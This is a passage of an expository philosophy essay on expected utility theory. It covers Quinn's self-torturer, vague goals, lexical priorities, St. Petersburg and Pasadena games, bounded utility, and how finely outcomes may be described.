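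Alex Voorhoeve and Ken Binmore suggested in 2006 that we think this because of a bias in judging small differences. Tenenbaum and Raffman answer that people usually correct such biases when someone points out that their preferences are intransitive, but here we don't know what to correct. They add that the man's preferences aren't an attempt to discover some further fact, so a bias couldn't make them mistaken. A realist about utility would disagree, because she thinks there is a fact about how much the pain matters to him, and he could misjudge it.

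### Where the total peaks

Elson argues that expected utility theory has a sensible implication here, which is that the man should turn the dial for a while and then stop. As an invented example, suppose each payment adds 1 to the man's utility and the pain at setting k subtracts k²/500.

| Setting | Money | Pain | Total | Effect of the next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | +0.998 |
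| 100 | 100 | −20 | 80 | +0.598 |
| 250 | 250 | −125 | 125 | −0.002 |
| 500 | 500 | −500 | 0 | −1.002 |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 | −1,000 | none |

The self-torturer should stop at setting 250, with $2.5 million. One more step would leave him worse off by only 0.002, the equivalent of $20, so it is understandable that he can't see what is wrong with it. At higher settings, it becomes harder to believe that he should refuse. The last step harms him about four times as much as the money benefits him, though it feels just as small as the first.

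If every step added the same value in money and the same amount of suffering, either all the steps would be worth taking or none would. In the table, the suffering grows faster as the dial goes up, whereas Arntzenius and McCarthy appeal to the declining value of money. Tenenbaum and Raffman object that the money might not lose its value fast enough to stop him before he would rather be back at 0, and that we could always raise the payments. But if his preferences fit a utility function, his utility can't fall below its starting level unless some step lowers it, so he can always avoid ending up worse off than he started by refusing the first step that does.

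The puzzle also arises without money. In *Self-Torturers without Diminishing Marginal Value* (2016), Richard Yetter Chappell replaces each payment with a short burst of euphoric pleasure, while each turn of the dial still slightly increases the man's pain for the rest of his life.

Nobody's preferences are as precise as the table, so Elson suggests that it is vague where the total peaks. He compares the puzzle to the paradox of the heap. Removing one grain never seems to stop a pile of sand from being a heap, but if it never did, a single grain would be a heap. Most philosophers conclude that removing some grain does make the difference, though we can't say which. Elson thinks that "the next step is always worth taking" is likewise false for some step we can't identify. The man should stop somewhere in the vague region around the peak, because anywhere else he could definitely do better.

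Tenenbaum and Raffman deny that this is the heap paradox, because at each step the man is weighing a little more pain against more money, not looking for the point where bearable pain becomes unbearable. Elson answers that it can also be vague whether one thing outweighs another.

Hrafn Asgeirsson raises a better objection in *The Influence of the Sorites Paradox in Practical Philosophy*. We can solve the heap paradox by rejecting the claim that one grain never makes a difference. But he argues that we can't reject the corresponding claim in Quinn's case, that each step is preferable, because it follows from Quinn's description, in which each step brings more money and no perceptible increase in pain.

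This would be decisive if "he can't feel the difference" meant that the pain was exactly the same. The indirect comparisons show that it can't mean this at every step. If he feels each step slightly, the description no longer implies that the money is worth the pain each time. That is then just a judgment, which Elson can reject.

### Goals that take time

Tenenbaum and Raffman think it is a mistake to look for the answer in the man's preferences between neighbouring settings. He also wants a life relatively free of pain, and they compare this goal to writing a book. You write a book through many small acts, and it is vague how many are enough. You might prefer reading one more newspaper article to working on the book, and reading it wouldn't stop you from finishing. But if you read the newspaper whenever you preferred to, you would never finish.

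Suppose you want to buy milk on your way home and will pass seven shops that sell it. Unlike writing a book, this errand has a last chance, because you can skip any of the first six shops but must stop at the seventh if you have skipped the others.

They propose that a vague goal gives you one requirement and a set of permissions:

- You must do enough, over the whole period, to achieve the goal.
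- At particular moments, you may work towards the goal even if, considering that moment alone, you would prefer to do something else.

A series of choices can therefore be irrational even if no single choice in it is. Tenenbaum developed this approach further in his 2020 book *Rational Powers in Action*.

Tenenbaum and Raffman think the self-torturer has two vague goals, to live relatively free of pain and to make enough money. The first permits him to stop turning the dial, and the second requires him not to stop too early. On their view, he is rational if he ends up with an acceptable amount of both. Quinn wanted him to pick a stopping point in advance and stick to it, a form of resolute choice. Tenenbaum and Raffman think he doesn't need a plan. If he meant to stop at 25 but stops at 26 instead, he has more money and an acceptable level of pain, so it is hard to see what he did wrong.

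They also think he should take the money for a single step if no more will follow. They imagine Barry, whose chronic back pain is as bad as one of the higher settings. Researchers offer him $100,000 for one injection that will make the pain imperceptibly worse. It seems permissible for him to accept, even if a self-torturer with the same pain ought to stop. Expected utility theory can't treat the two differently if their options are otherwise the same.

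But they may not be the same, because Barry hasn't been collecting payments. If he is poorer than the self-torturer, the money is worth more to him, and the theory can recommend that he accept and the self-torturer refuse. To remove this difference we have to make Barry equally rich, but then it is less obvious that he should take the money.

Smoking is a more troublesome example for the theory. Suppose each cigarette gives a woman the same pleasure b and has the same small chance p of causing cancer, which would do her harm c. If she smokes n cigarettes, her chance of cancer is at most np. If smoking that many isn't worth it, nb must be less than npc, so b is less than pc, and even the first cigarette isn't worth it. Tenenbaum and Raffman think this conclusion is too strict, because it seems rational to smoke a few cigarettes and then quit.

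A defender of expected utility can accept the result and point out that smoking a few cigarettes is only a tiny mistake. The result also depends on every cigarette being equally pleasant. If the first few are better than the rest, the smoker may smoke those and stop.

Chappell doubts that people have vague goals of this kind. In *Do we have Vague Projects?* (2016), he argues that our interest in avoiding pain is graded, not vague, since less pain is always better. He also finds it strange to write a book aiming for some vague level of "good enough". He seems right about pain. The self-torturer has no reason to settle for an acceptable result if he can tell that another would be better, though often he can't.

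### Imitating the rule with utilities

Savage counted a whole plan as one act, so we could also apply expected utility theory to complete courses of action. The man then chooses once from 1,001 plans, each to stop at a particular setting. To imitate Tenenbaum and Raffman's rule, we could give every acceptable plan a utility of 1 and the others 0. But this requires a sharp boundary between acceptable and unacceptable plans. It also makes him indifferent between stopping at 200 and at 201, although he prefers the extra $10,000.

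A set of utility functions does better. Suppose that each function rises to a single peak and then falls, and that every setting from 150 to 350 is the peak of some function. Every function ranks stopping at 150 above stopping earlier, and stopping at 350 above stopping later, so the self-torturer shouldn't stop outside this range. Each setting within it is best according to some function, so no other setting is better according to all of them. This gives him much the same freedom as Tenenbaum and Raffman's rule, though the exact limits of 150 and 350 are artificial, as they would be for any such set.

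But he can't prefer every step if these functions represent his preferences. Some of them peak before 300 and rank 301 below 300, so he doesn't prefer 301 to 300 even when that is the only choice he will face. We could fix this by treating setting 301 as a different outcome when he reaches it in a one-off choice, much as we redescribed the polite guest's slices of cake. But the guest cared about the difference we added. The self-torturer cares only about money and pain, so the new descriptions would fit his choices without reflecting his reasons for them.

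Whether expected utility theory can capture the example therefore depends on how much of it we think is rational. It seems clear that the self-torturer should turn the dial at least a few times and stop well before the agony, and that many stopping points are acceptable. A set of utility functions can represent all of this. The theory can't represent a preference for every step, but the case that this preference is rational is much weaker once we see that small increases in pain are bad for him.

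### Could "better than" itself go round in a circle?

Asgeirsson reads Quinn as holding that rational preferences can be intransitive but that "better than" is transitive. Larry Temkin argued in 1996 that "better than, all things considered" may be intransitive too, developing an argument that Stuart Rachels introduced in 1993. If Temkin is right, even a person who always prefers what is really better may break the transitivity axiom.

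Temkin's argument rests on three claims:

- Any unpleasant experience is better than one that is only slightly less intense but lasts twice as long.
- Unpleasant experiences form a continuum from extreme torture to the mild discomfort of a hangnail.
- Mild discomfort for a whole life, however long, is better than two years of excruciating torture.

The argument starts with two years of torture. By the first claim, torture that is slightly less intense but lasts twice as long is worse. Repeating this change eventually leaves only mild discomfort. If "better than" is transitive, the discomfort must be worse than the original torture, but by the third claim it is better.

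The most common reply is that this is the heap paradox. Temkin answers that convention can settle what counts as bald, but not what is good. Asgeirsson also rejects the comparison with heaps, for the same reason as in Quinn's case. But we can question the first claim without appealing to heaps. If the continuum has fifty steps, the discomfort at the end lasts more than two quadrillion years. By the third claim, even that is less bad than two years of torture, so there must be a limit to how bad mild discomfort can be, however long it lasts. Near that limit, doubling the discomfort's length makes it almost no worse, and making it slightly milder could easily matter more. The first claim is plausible for pains that last days or years, but we have no comparable reason to believe it for pains that last trillions of years.

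Temkin no longer clearly favours giving up transitivity. He now presents the argument as a dilemma and thinks people will disagree for years about which premise to reject.

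## Absolute priorities and infinite gambles: when real-valued utilities fail

Temkin's argument relies on the claim that mild discomfort, however long it lasts, is never as bad as two years of torture. Some people similarly think that no number of minor pains is as bad as a death. Suppose a doctor with this view could cure a million people's headaches with a drug that might kill one of them. She would gladly use the drug if it were perfectly safe, but not if it carried any chance of a death, however small.

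### No risk is small enough

Let H be curing the headaches with no deaths, N doing nothing, and D a death. The doctor prefers H to N and N to D. Continuity then requires some probability p at which N is exactly as good as the gamble pH + (1 − p)D. But she prefers the drug if it is certain to be safe (p = 1) and prefers doing nothing at any lower p, so no such p exists.

No real-valued utility function represents her either. Give N a utility of 0, H a utility of 1 and D a utility of −k, where k can be as large as we like. A drug that kills someone with probability q then has an expected utility of

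(1 − q) × 1 − q × k = 1 − q(1 + k),

which is above 0 whenever q is below 1/(1 + k). If a death is a trillion times as bad as curing the headaches is good, she has to accept any risk below about one in a trillion. Raising k lowers this limit but never removes it. A set of utility functions doesn't help, because every function in the set ranks some sufficiently safe drug above doing nothing.

The doctor's preferences can satisfy completeness, transitivity and independence, so she has to violate only the fourth axiom, continuity. Savage's theory excludes her through its assumption about small probabilities. Under this assumption, if you prefer act f to act g, you can divide the states into finitely many events so that changing what either act yields on any one of them, even to your own death, wouldn't reverse your preference. In *A Savage-Like Axiomatization for Nonstandard Expected Utility*,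 Molnar (2017) imagines an economist who accepts Savage's other postulates but won't bet his life against a penny at any odds. Savage's assumption requires him to accept such a bet if the odds are good enough.

### Walking to the shops

The standard objection is that nearly all of us accept tiny risks of death for small benefits. Francis's *Summary* of Beckstead and Thomas's *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values* (2023) gives the example of walking to the shops. A car might kill you on the way, but it would be unreasonably timid to stay at home and run out of toilet paper.

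The doctor could answer that staying at home has risks too. But then she should do whichever is less likely to kill her, and running out of toilet paper shouldn't affect her decision.

She might also say that she can take risks with her own life but not with other people's. But suppose each of her million patients would accept a one-in-a-billion risk of death to get rid of a headache. If she withholds the drug because of the roughly one-in-a-thousand chance that somebody will die, she is refusing what every patient would choose. That seems overprotective, but it isn't inconsistent. Our own willingness to take small risks shows only that we don't share her priorities.

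### Lists instead of numbers

In 1954, the mathematician Melvin Hausner showed that without the continuity axiom, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem yields utilities that are ordered lists of numbers rather than single numbers. We compare two lists as we order words in a dictionary, starting with the first entry and moving to the next only if there is a tie. Philosophers call the priority of earlier entries over later ones "lexical".

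For the doctor, the first entry can be minus the number of deaths, and the second can be the number of headaches cured. We calculate the expected value of each entry separately.

| Option | Deaths (negative) | Headaches cured |
|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 |
| Weak but perfectly safe drug | 0 | 1,000 |
| Strong drug, one-in-a-billion chance of a death | −0.000000001 | 1,000,000 |

She chooses the weak drug. It is equal to doing nothing on deaths and better on headaches, while the strong drug is worse on deaths. She is still maximizing a probability-weighted average. Independence also still holds, because mixing the same third lottery into two options adds the same amounts to both lists.

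Another method is to use non-standard numbers, such as the hyperreals. These include the real numbers as well as infinitely large and infinitely small ones, and they obey the usual rules of arithmetic. Let ω be a number larger than every real number, and let a death have a utility of −ω. If each cured headache is worth 1, the strong drug has an expected utility of 1,000,000 − ω/1,000,000,000. This is infinitely negative, because an infinite number divided by a billion is still infinite.

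Non-standard numbers also allow infinitely small probabilities. A 1/ω chance of a death has an expected disutility of only 1, so the doctor would accept it to cure two headaches. Molnar's economist likewise wouldn't mind risking his life if the odds in his favour were "literally infinite". Molnar claims that a weaker version of Savage's assumption yields a representation of this kind. But the short proof treats the set of states as interchangeable with its non-standard counterpart, which is larger if the set is infinite. The result therefore needs a better argument.

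Giving a death a utility of −∞ wouldn't work. Any option that risks a death would then have an expected utility of −∞, so the doctor would be indifferent between a one-in-a-billion chance of a death and a certain one. With lists or hyperreals, she still prefers the smaller risk.

### The top value takes over

The headaches affect the doctor's choice only if her options carry exactly the same risk of death, which almost never happens in real life. If two painkillers differ in risk by one part in a trillion trillion, she has to choose the safer one, even if it hardly works. She also has to spend her clinic's whole budget on lowering one patient's risk of death by that same amount before spending anything on headaches. Her choices therefore depend on differences in probability that nobody could estimate.

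She could ignore any risk below, say, one in a million, but small risks add up. She would then approve each prescription with a one-in-two-million risk of death, and after two million of them there would be a 63% chance that at least one person had died.

A more sensible policy is to treat a death as a trillion times as bad as the headaches, but not infinitely worse. She would still refuse nearly every risk she could measure, and ordinary expected utility would represent her preferences. It would be very hard to tell from her choices whether she followed this policy or gave death absolute priority. So real-valued utilities can't represent absolute priority exactly, but they can approximate it as closely as we like.

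### A game worth more than any of its prizes

Real-valued utilities can also fail when every outcome has a finite value, if there is no limit to how large those values can be. The classic example is the St. Petersburg game, which Nicolaus Bernoulli described in 1713. You toss a fair coin until it lands heads. If this happens on toss n, you win 2ⁿ dollars. The average payout is infinite, but few people would pay much to play. Declining marginal utility can explain this if the prizes are money, but not if they are units of utility. The expected utility of the game is then

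½ × 2 + ¼ × 4 + ⅛ × 8 + … = 1 + 1 + 1 + …,

which has no finite sum.

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem covers only lotteries with finitely many outcomes, so it doesn't apply here. The forum post *VNM agents and lotteries involving an infinite number of possible outcomes* points out that extending the theorem to infinitely many outcomes requires a further assumption.

*Infinite Prospects* (Russell and Isaacs 2020) shows that calling the game's value infinite doesn't help either. Suppose we stop the game after n tosses and pay nothing if no heads has come up. This shorter game has an expected utility of n. The full game is always at least as good and sometimes better, so it must be worth more than n, whatever n is. That makes it worth more than every finite prize. But the full game always pays a finite prize, so it would be better than whatever it pays, and therefore better than itself.

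The game is better than every outcome of finite value and worse than every outcome of infinite value, so no possible outcome is exactly as good. We therefore can't give the game a utility of any kind, including a list or a hyperreal number, because a guaranteed outcome with that utility would be better or worse than the game.

### A sum that depends on the order

Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced a more troublesome game in *Vexing expectations* (2004). In the Pasadena game, you again toss a coin until it lands heads, but if that takes n tosses, you receive (−1)ⁿ⁻¹ × 2ⁿ/n units of utility, so rewards alternate with penalties as n increases. The Altadena game gives you one unit more in every case.

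| First heads on toss | Probability | Pasadena pays | Probability × payment | Altadena pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 2 | 1/4 | −2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | 8/3 | 1/3 | 11/3 |
| 4 | 1/16 | −4 | −1/4 | −3 |

If we add up the fourth column from top to bottom, we get

1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + … = ln 2, or about 0.69.

But suppose we take two penalties after each reward:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + …

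Subtracting the first penalty in each group from the reward before it gives 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + …, which is half the earlier series. The total is now about 0.35, although only the order of the terms has changed.

We can get any total we like by reordering the rewards and penalties. The rewards alone add up to infinity, and so do the penalties. To reach 10, we add rewards until we pass 10, then penalties until we fall below it, then rewards again, and so on. The rewards and penalties shrink toward zero, so the total settles on 10.

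*Putting Expectations in Order* (2022) defends standard decision theory by arguing that it is right to be sensitive to order. The tosses come in a natural order, and summing in that order gives ln 2. But we could offer the same prizes with the same probabilities by spinning a wheel once, with sectors covering 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on of its edge. No prize would then come before another, yet the game would seem just as good.

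Altadena is clearly better than Pasadena because it pays one unit more however the coin lands. Neither game has a definite expected utility, so expected utility can't rank them. The standard axioms don't rank them either. Hájek and Nover (2008), in *Complex Expectations*, discuss Terrence Fine's proof that any finite values for Pasadena, Altadena and St. Petersburg are consistent with those axioms, even values that put Pasadena above Altadena.

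### Ranking the games anyway

Mark Colyvan proposed comparing two acts without first giving each a value. In each state, take the difference between their utilities, multiply it by the state's probability, and add up the results. The relative expected utility of f over g is

P(E₁)[u(f in E₁) − u(g in E₁)] + P(E₂)[u(f in E₂) − u(g in E₂)] + …

f is preferable if the total is positive. If Altadena and Pasadena use the same coin, the difference is 1 in every state, so the total is ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1. The method agrees with expected utility when there are finitely many states.

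However, the total can be undefined even when two games are obviously equally good. Suppose one St. Petersburg game pays when a coin first lands heads, and another pays when the same coin first lands tails. They offer the same chances of the same prizes. But if the first toss lands heads, the heads game pays 2 and the tails game pays at least 4. The weighted differences add up to minus infinity in these states and plus infinity in the rest. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a theory by Christopher Meacham that avoids this problem by ranking each game's outcomes from worst to best and then subtracting in that order, so it counts these two games as equally good.

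Kenny Easwaran suggests valuing a game by its weak expectation, the number your average winnings per play will probably be close to if you play enough times. More plays can bring that probability as close to 1 as you like. The Pasadena game has a weak expectation of ln 2, and the Altadena game's is one unit higher. The Pasadena game has no ordinary, or strong, expectation, because rare but enormous wins and losses keep disturbing the average, however long you play.

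Alexander (2011), in *Expectations and choiceworthiness*, uses a modified Pasadena game to argue that a weak expectation may be a very poor guide to the value of playing once. Some games also have no weak expectation. Suppose the St. Petersburg prizes alternate in sign, so that you win 2, lose 4, win 8, lose 16 and so on. Your average payoff never converges, even in Easwaran's sense. Colyvan's method can rank a version with one unit added to every payment above the original, but only if both versions use the same coin tosses. Wilkinson (2024), in *Flummoxing expectations*, shows more generally that the proposed extensions of expected utility often fail to rank options when the right ranking seems obvious.

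More recent work on unbounded utility tries to fill these gaps. One approach uses symmetry. Suppose that a ranking of prospects shouldn't change if we add the same amount to every outcome's value or double every value, and that it should reverse if we switch gains and losses. Let v be the value of the alternating St. Petersburg game. Half the time it pays 2 at once. Otherwise, you face the same game with every payment doubled and its sign switched, which is worth −2v. So

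v = ½ × 2 + ½ × (−2v) = 1 − v,

and v must be ½. The same principles, together with standard axioms, give Pasadena a value of ln 2. The short calculation assumes that the game has a value in the first place. For the original St. Petersburg game it would give v = 1 + v, which is impossible, as we should expect from Russell and Isaacs's argument.

These games may matter even though nobody could pay the prizes. Wilkinson, in *The Unexpected Value of the Future*, argues that our evidence about humanity's future may support probabilities with the same structure as the Pasadena game. If so, people who judge actions only by the expected sum of everyone's welfare would have to say that nothing we can do is better than anything else.

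### A limit on utility

None of these games is possible if utility is bounded, meaning that every outcome's utility lies between a fixed lower limit and a fixed upper limit. If the upper limit is 1,000, for example, no game can have an expected utility above 1,000.

Savage's postulates imply that utility is bounded. He needed a seventh postulate to cover acts with infinitely many possible outcomes: if you prefer an act g to every possible outcome of an act f, you must find g at least as good as f, and likewise with the preferences reversed. Molnar restates the full theorem as Peter Fishburn proved it, with a utility function that is always bounded.

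The St. Petersburg game shows why. If there were no upper limit, the game would be one of Savage's acts, and it would be better than any of its prizes. Raising the prize for heads on the first toss from 2 to 3 must make the game strictly better. But every prize in the improved game is finite, and so worse than the original game. By the seventh postulate, the original is then at least as good as the improved version, which is a contradiction.

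Von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms don't require bounded utility if we apply them only to lotteries with finitely many outcomes. *Utility need not be bounded*, another forum post, proposes a version of Savage's axioms that doesn't require the person to rank every possible act. The St. Petersburg game then has a lower status than ordinary acts, and the theory excludes the alternating version. This is a fair reply to anyone who argues from Savage's theorem that utility must be bounded, but it leaves us without advice about the excluded games.

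A person with bounded utility becomes almost indifferent between very large goods. Suppose she values saving n lives at n/(n + 1,000), which approaches 1 as n grows. Saving a million people is then worth 0.999001, while a 99.9% chance of saving any larger number is worth less than 0.999. So she would rather save a million people for certain than have a 99.9% chance of saving everyone who will ever live. A different function would change where this happens, but any upper limit produces some choice like it.

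Russell and Isaacs quote another example, from Vann McGee. If the value of your future happiness is bounded, there must be some date so distant that you would give up a thousand years of utter happiness starting then for a Snickers bar today. They note that this assumes the bar adds the same utility whatever your future holds.

### Ten times as long, with slightly worse odds

Beckstead and Thomas show that giving up expected utility doesn't remove the problem. In their example, you are on your deathbed and God gives you a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for a ticket that gives you ten years with probability 0.999. He keeps offering exchanges, each of which multiplies the years by ten and the probability by 0.999. After 50,000 exchanges, your ticket is for 10^50,000 years, but the chance of getting them is less than one in 10²¹, and you die that night.

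Every way of ranking such tickets has at least one of these features:

- It is timid: at some point, a tiny reduction in the chance of a prize is too much to accept, however much larger the prize becomes.
- It is reckless: for any sure prize and any chance, however tiny, that chance of some larger prize is better.
- It is intransitive: each ticket can be better than the one before without the last being better than the first.

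An expected utility maximizer is timid if their utility function u has an upper limit, and reckless if it has none. A chance p of a prize y has an expected utility of p × u(y), which can be as large as we like if u has no upper limit. Buchak's theory gives the same result, because it only replaces p with r(p). In *On two arguments for fanaticism*, Russell discusses a similar kind of recklessness that also applies to disasters, so that for any bad outcome, a tiny chance of some extreme disaster is worse.

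Timid rankings have some strange consequences. Suppose that ten billion years of happy life come very close to the upper limit. You can choose between two bets on a coin toss:

| Bet | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10¹⁰ happy years | an hour of misery |
| B | 10⁸⁰ happy years | an hour and one second of misery |

You might have to choose A to avoid one second of misery, even though B offers vastly more happiness. Beckstead and Thomas also object that distant events would matter too much. If good lives in remote galaxies have already brought the value of the world close to its limit, lifting hundreds of millions of people out of extreme poverty would add almost no value.

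Another way to be timid is to ignore very small probabilities. But almost any outcome is improbable if we describe it in enough detail. Ten happy years could go in countless slightly different ways, each with a tiny probability, and we can't ignore them all. Beckstead and Thomas improve the idea by ignoring only the best and worst ends of a prospect's range of outcomes, except to break ties. This creates a sharp threshold. Saving one life with a probability just above the threshold can be better than saving any number of lives with a probability just below it.

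Recklessness seems no easier to accept. If you are reckless, you can choose prizes x₁, x₂, x₃ and so on so that a 1/2ⁿ chance of each prize xₙ is better than getting the previous one for certain. A game that offers all these chances together is then better than any of its prizes, as in the St. Petersburg game. You must therefore give up one of two very plausible principles. The first is that if a prospect is better than every possible outcome of another, it is better than that other prospect. The second is that if a prospect turns out at least as well as another in every state, it is at least as good.

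Recklessness also leads back to absolute priorities. Suppose endless happy life is possible, and better than any finite amount. If you are reckless, you prefer a one-in-a-trillion chance of some huge but finite number of happy years to a hundred years for certain. The same chance of endless life must be better still. This reasoning applies to any chance, however small, and any finite number of years, so you would give up any finite life for any chance of an endless one, which violates continuity just as the doctor's preferences do.

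Russell and Isaacs distrust one reason for accepting a limit on utility, the intuition that it's foolish to stake a great deal on a tiny chance of a huge prize. They distrust it because people reason badly about large numbers, and they cite a 1992 experiment in which people offered no more to save 20,000 birds than others offered to save 2,000.

### Limited numbers, but no limit on priorities

Russell and Isaacs have a better argument for a limit. Suppose you hold a ticket for one St. Petersburg game, and someone else holds a ticket for another game with a separate coin. If you learned your game's result, you would prefer the other ticket whatever it was, because every result is finite. But if you learned the other game's result, you would prefer your own ticket. So if your preferences ought to match the ones you know you would have after learning the result, you should prefer each ticket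 to the other.

Russell and Isaacs's axiom of countable independence is a version of the sure-thing principle for lotteries with infinitely many parts. It says that replacing each part of a mixture with something at least as good never makes the mixture worse, and makes it better if any replacement is strictly better. Ordinary independence implies this only for finitely many parts. Anyone who prefers the St. Petersburg game to each of its prizes violates countable independence. The game is a mixture of its prizes, so replacing every prize with another ticket for the game would have to improve it, but a mixture of identical tickets is the same game.

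Countable independence doesn't require real-valued utilities, though. Russell (2020), in *Non-Archimedean Preferences Over Countable Lotteries*, proves that ordered, possibly infinite lists of bounded numbers can represent complete and transitive preferences if and only if those preferences satisfy countable independence. The doctor can therefore give deaths absolute priority over headaches, as long as the disvalue of more deaths and the value of curing more headaches both level off.

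The theorem also restricts how priorities can be arranged. You can give today's happiness absolute priority over tomorrow's, tomorrow's over the next day's, and so on forever. But you can't give each day absolute priority over the one before, because there would then be no most important day. Russell and Isaacs find this restriction surprising, and accept it only because it follows from countable independence.

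They also remain unsure whether rationality requires countable independence. Arntzenius, Elga and Hawthorne describe a Methuselah who would take any chance of extra years of life, however small, over a certain dollar if the number of years were large enough. His preferences seem reasonable, but no bounded utility function represents them. Using lists of bounded numbers as utilities doesn't help unless he values some finite lifespan infinitely more than a dollar.

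An unbounded utility function can represent Methuselah's choices between gambles with finitely many outcomes, so he obeys all four of von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms for those gambles. He is a counterexample only if we also require him to put a value on every infinite gamble, which seems a demanding requirement for someone who only wants to live longer.

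## How finely may outcomes be described?

Describing outcomes in more detail helped with the polite guest, the mother's coin and some of the people who avoid Ellsberg's unknown odds. It wouldn't make real-valued utilities fit the doctor who won't risk a death, because her view of how much deaths and headaches matter is unusual.

Defenders of the theory can try this whenever somebody seems to break an axiom. If nothing limits them, nobody can ever break one.

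### A utility function for anyone at all

Gustafsson's coffee drinker prefers one lump of sugar to two, two to three, and three to one. No utility function fits her if the outcomes are just cups of coffee. But suppose an outcome also includes which cup she chose and which cups were on offer. We can then give a utility of 1 to every outcome in which she chooses the cup she prefers from the pair, and 0 to the rest, so that she maximizes utility every time. For example, "one lump, when the other cup had two" gets 1, but "one lump, when the other cup had three" gets 0.

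Uncertainty makes no difference, because an option has the same utility in every state, either 1 or 0, and that is therefore its expected utility. The same method works for the self-torturer at every setting of the dial, and even for the doctor. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, thinks this is the right result. For any behaviour, we can imagine someone whose only goal is to behave in exactly that way, and doing so is surely a good means to her goal.

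If an outcome includes the chosen act but not the menu, the theory still excludes the coffee drinker, because each act needs a single value and her preferences are circular. The blog post *Buchak on risk and rationality III*, an early version of an argument by Richard Pettigrew, explains why the theory excludes very little else. We can number the gambles in order of preference, pick any probability function, and choose utilities for each gamble's prizes so that their probability-weighted average equals the gamble's number.

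The simplest way is to give every prize the number of the gamble it came from. Suppose someone ranks Allais's gambles in the order A, B, D, C, and we number them 4, 3, 2 and 1. Whatever she wins from B is then worth 3, so B has an expected utility of 3. (The method does need a ranking that real numbers can follow, so it fails for the doctor if she ranks every possible combination of risks and cures.)

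This works whatever probabilities we attribute to her, even certainty that ball 11 will come up. We also can't infer her choice between C and D from her choice between A and B, because the two pairs no longer share any outcomes. Buchak calls this problem "belief and desire proliferation".

Baccelli and Mongin quote Howard Raiffa's 1968 complaint that once we add regret to the Allais gambles, a prize of zero in one gamble is no longer the same outcome as a prize of zero in another. Amos Tversky wrote in 1975 that without constraints on how we interpret outcomes, the theory is empty both as a description of how people choose and as a standard for how they should.

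### What the theorems need

Our 1s and 0s only mark what the person does, so we could have used 7 and 3 instead. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, and Savage, meant something more by utility. In the example of the three holidays, Bangkok had a utility of 3/4 because you found it exactly as good as a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam.

A representation theorem starts from preferences over a huge range of prospects like that one, most of which nobody will ever offer you. We gave the polite guest a utility of 1 for taking the small slice and 2 for taking the medium slice, in each case with a larger slice left on the plate, and a utility of 0 for being rude. If these numbers measure anything, he must be indifferent between politely taking the small slice and an even chance of politely taking the medium one or being rude. His answers about this gamble and many others might violate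 independence, so the theory can still fail to represent his preferences after we have redescribed the slices.

But we have to keep the list of outcomes fixed while we ask. If we split an outcome every time he gives an awkward answer, we'll end up with 1s and 0s again. In 1979, MacCrimmon and Larsson called for a balance between redefining outcomes and letting a violation stand, but didn't say what that balance should be.

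Wedgwood points out in *Must rational intentions maximize utility?* that the theorems also require us to have infinitely many preferences, which seems impossible for creatures with finite minds. James Joyce's answer is to require only that we could extend a person's actual preferences to cover the full range of prospects without violating the axioms. This sounds reasonable as long as the extra prospects make sense.

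### Acts that nobody could perform

Savage's theory requires some acts that make no sense. Ahmed explains in *Lara Buchak's Risk and Rationality* that Savage's acts are all the functions from states to outcomes. An act can therefore pair any outcome with any state, and for each outcome there is a constant act that yields it in every state. Savage uses a person's preferences between constant acts to determine which outcomes they prefer.

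A constant act is easy to imagine if the outcomes are sums of money. It is harder to imagine if one outcome is "Ben gets the treat after a fair toss" and in one state there is no coin in the house, because the constant act has to produce a fair toss in that state too.

Including disappointment in the description of outcomes leads to a contradiction. If one outcome is "winning nothing on the only ball that didn't pay", the constant act for that outcome yields it on all 100 balls, so each of them is the only ball that didn't pay. If outcomes include menus, a guest choosing between two slices needs an act that yields "the medium slice, chosen from three", even though only two are on offer.

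Wedgwood shows how easily a defender of expected utility can end up in this position. Suppose we define preference by choice, so that you prefer A to B if you would count A but not B as an acceptable choice. Someone who can't rank law and music finds both acceptable when they are the only careers on offer. If we add a better-paid job in law, the original law job is no longer acceptable, but music still is. So she now prefers music to the original law job, though neither has changed. The obvious remedy is to treat "law, when a better-paid job in law was available" as a separate prospect. But then we can no longer put the same prospect into different lotteries, which the theorem requires us to do.

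Wedgwood concludes that the full range of prospects doesn't exist, so we can't extend anyone's preferences to it. That seems slightly too strong, because we can still write impossible acts as rows in a table and rank them in a way that satisfies the axioms. But the ranking would be ours rather than the person's, and different rankings would give her different utilities and probabilities, as with Anna's drinks, where two different probabilities of hot weather fitted her preferences.

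Jeffrey's theory avoids impossible acts, but its probabilities often aren't unique. Mongin and Baccelli also doubt that it solves the underlying problem. They quote Bolker's own admission that the theory blurs "the often useful distinction among acts, consequences and events", and they think we can't explain how these three things fit together by merging them. (Bradley's extension of the theory separates them again.)

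A realist about utility has a simpler answer. If a person values the treat more after a fair toss, that is a fact about her and doesn't depend on an impossible act, though we can't use Savage's theorem to prove it.

### Which differences count?

Philosophers have proposed rules for when to separate outcomes. Buchak distinguishes three, which Baccelli and Mongin discuss:

- John Broome separates two outcomes if and only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one of them.
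- James Dreier separates them if and only if the person actually prefers one of them.
- Philip Pettit separates them if and only if they differ in some property that the person wants or wants to avoid.

Under Gustafsson's rule, which is close to Broome's, two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires you to be indifferent between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain.

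All these rules let us count the polite guest's medium slice as a different outcome when a larger one is there, because it is reasonable to prefer a slice he can take politely, he does prefer it, and politeness is a property he wants. The rules disagree about his twin, who makes the same choices but doesn't care about manners. Dreier and Pettit would treat the twin's medium slice as the same outcome whether or not a larger one is there, so he would still be inconsistent. Broome would treat it as two outcomes, because someone could reasonably care about the difference.

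Dreier objects that this excuses too much. A person may not have the preference that would explain his choices, so his apparent mistake may be real. But Broome's rule only determines which outcomes can have different utilities. The twin is indifferent between the two kinds of medium slice, so both should get the same utility, and then no utility function fits his choices. Dreier's objection therefore works only against someone who infers the twin's preferences from his choices alone.

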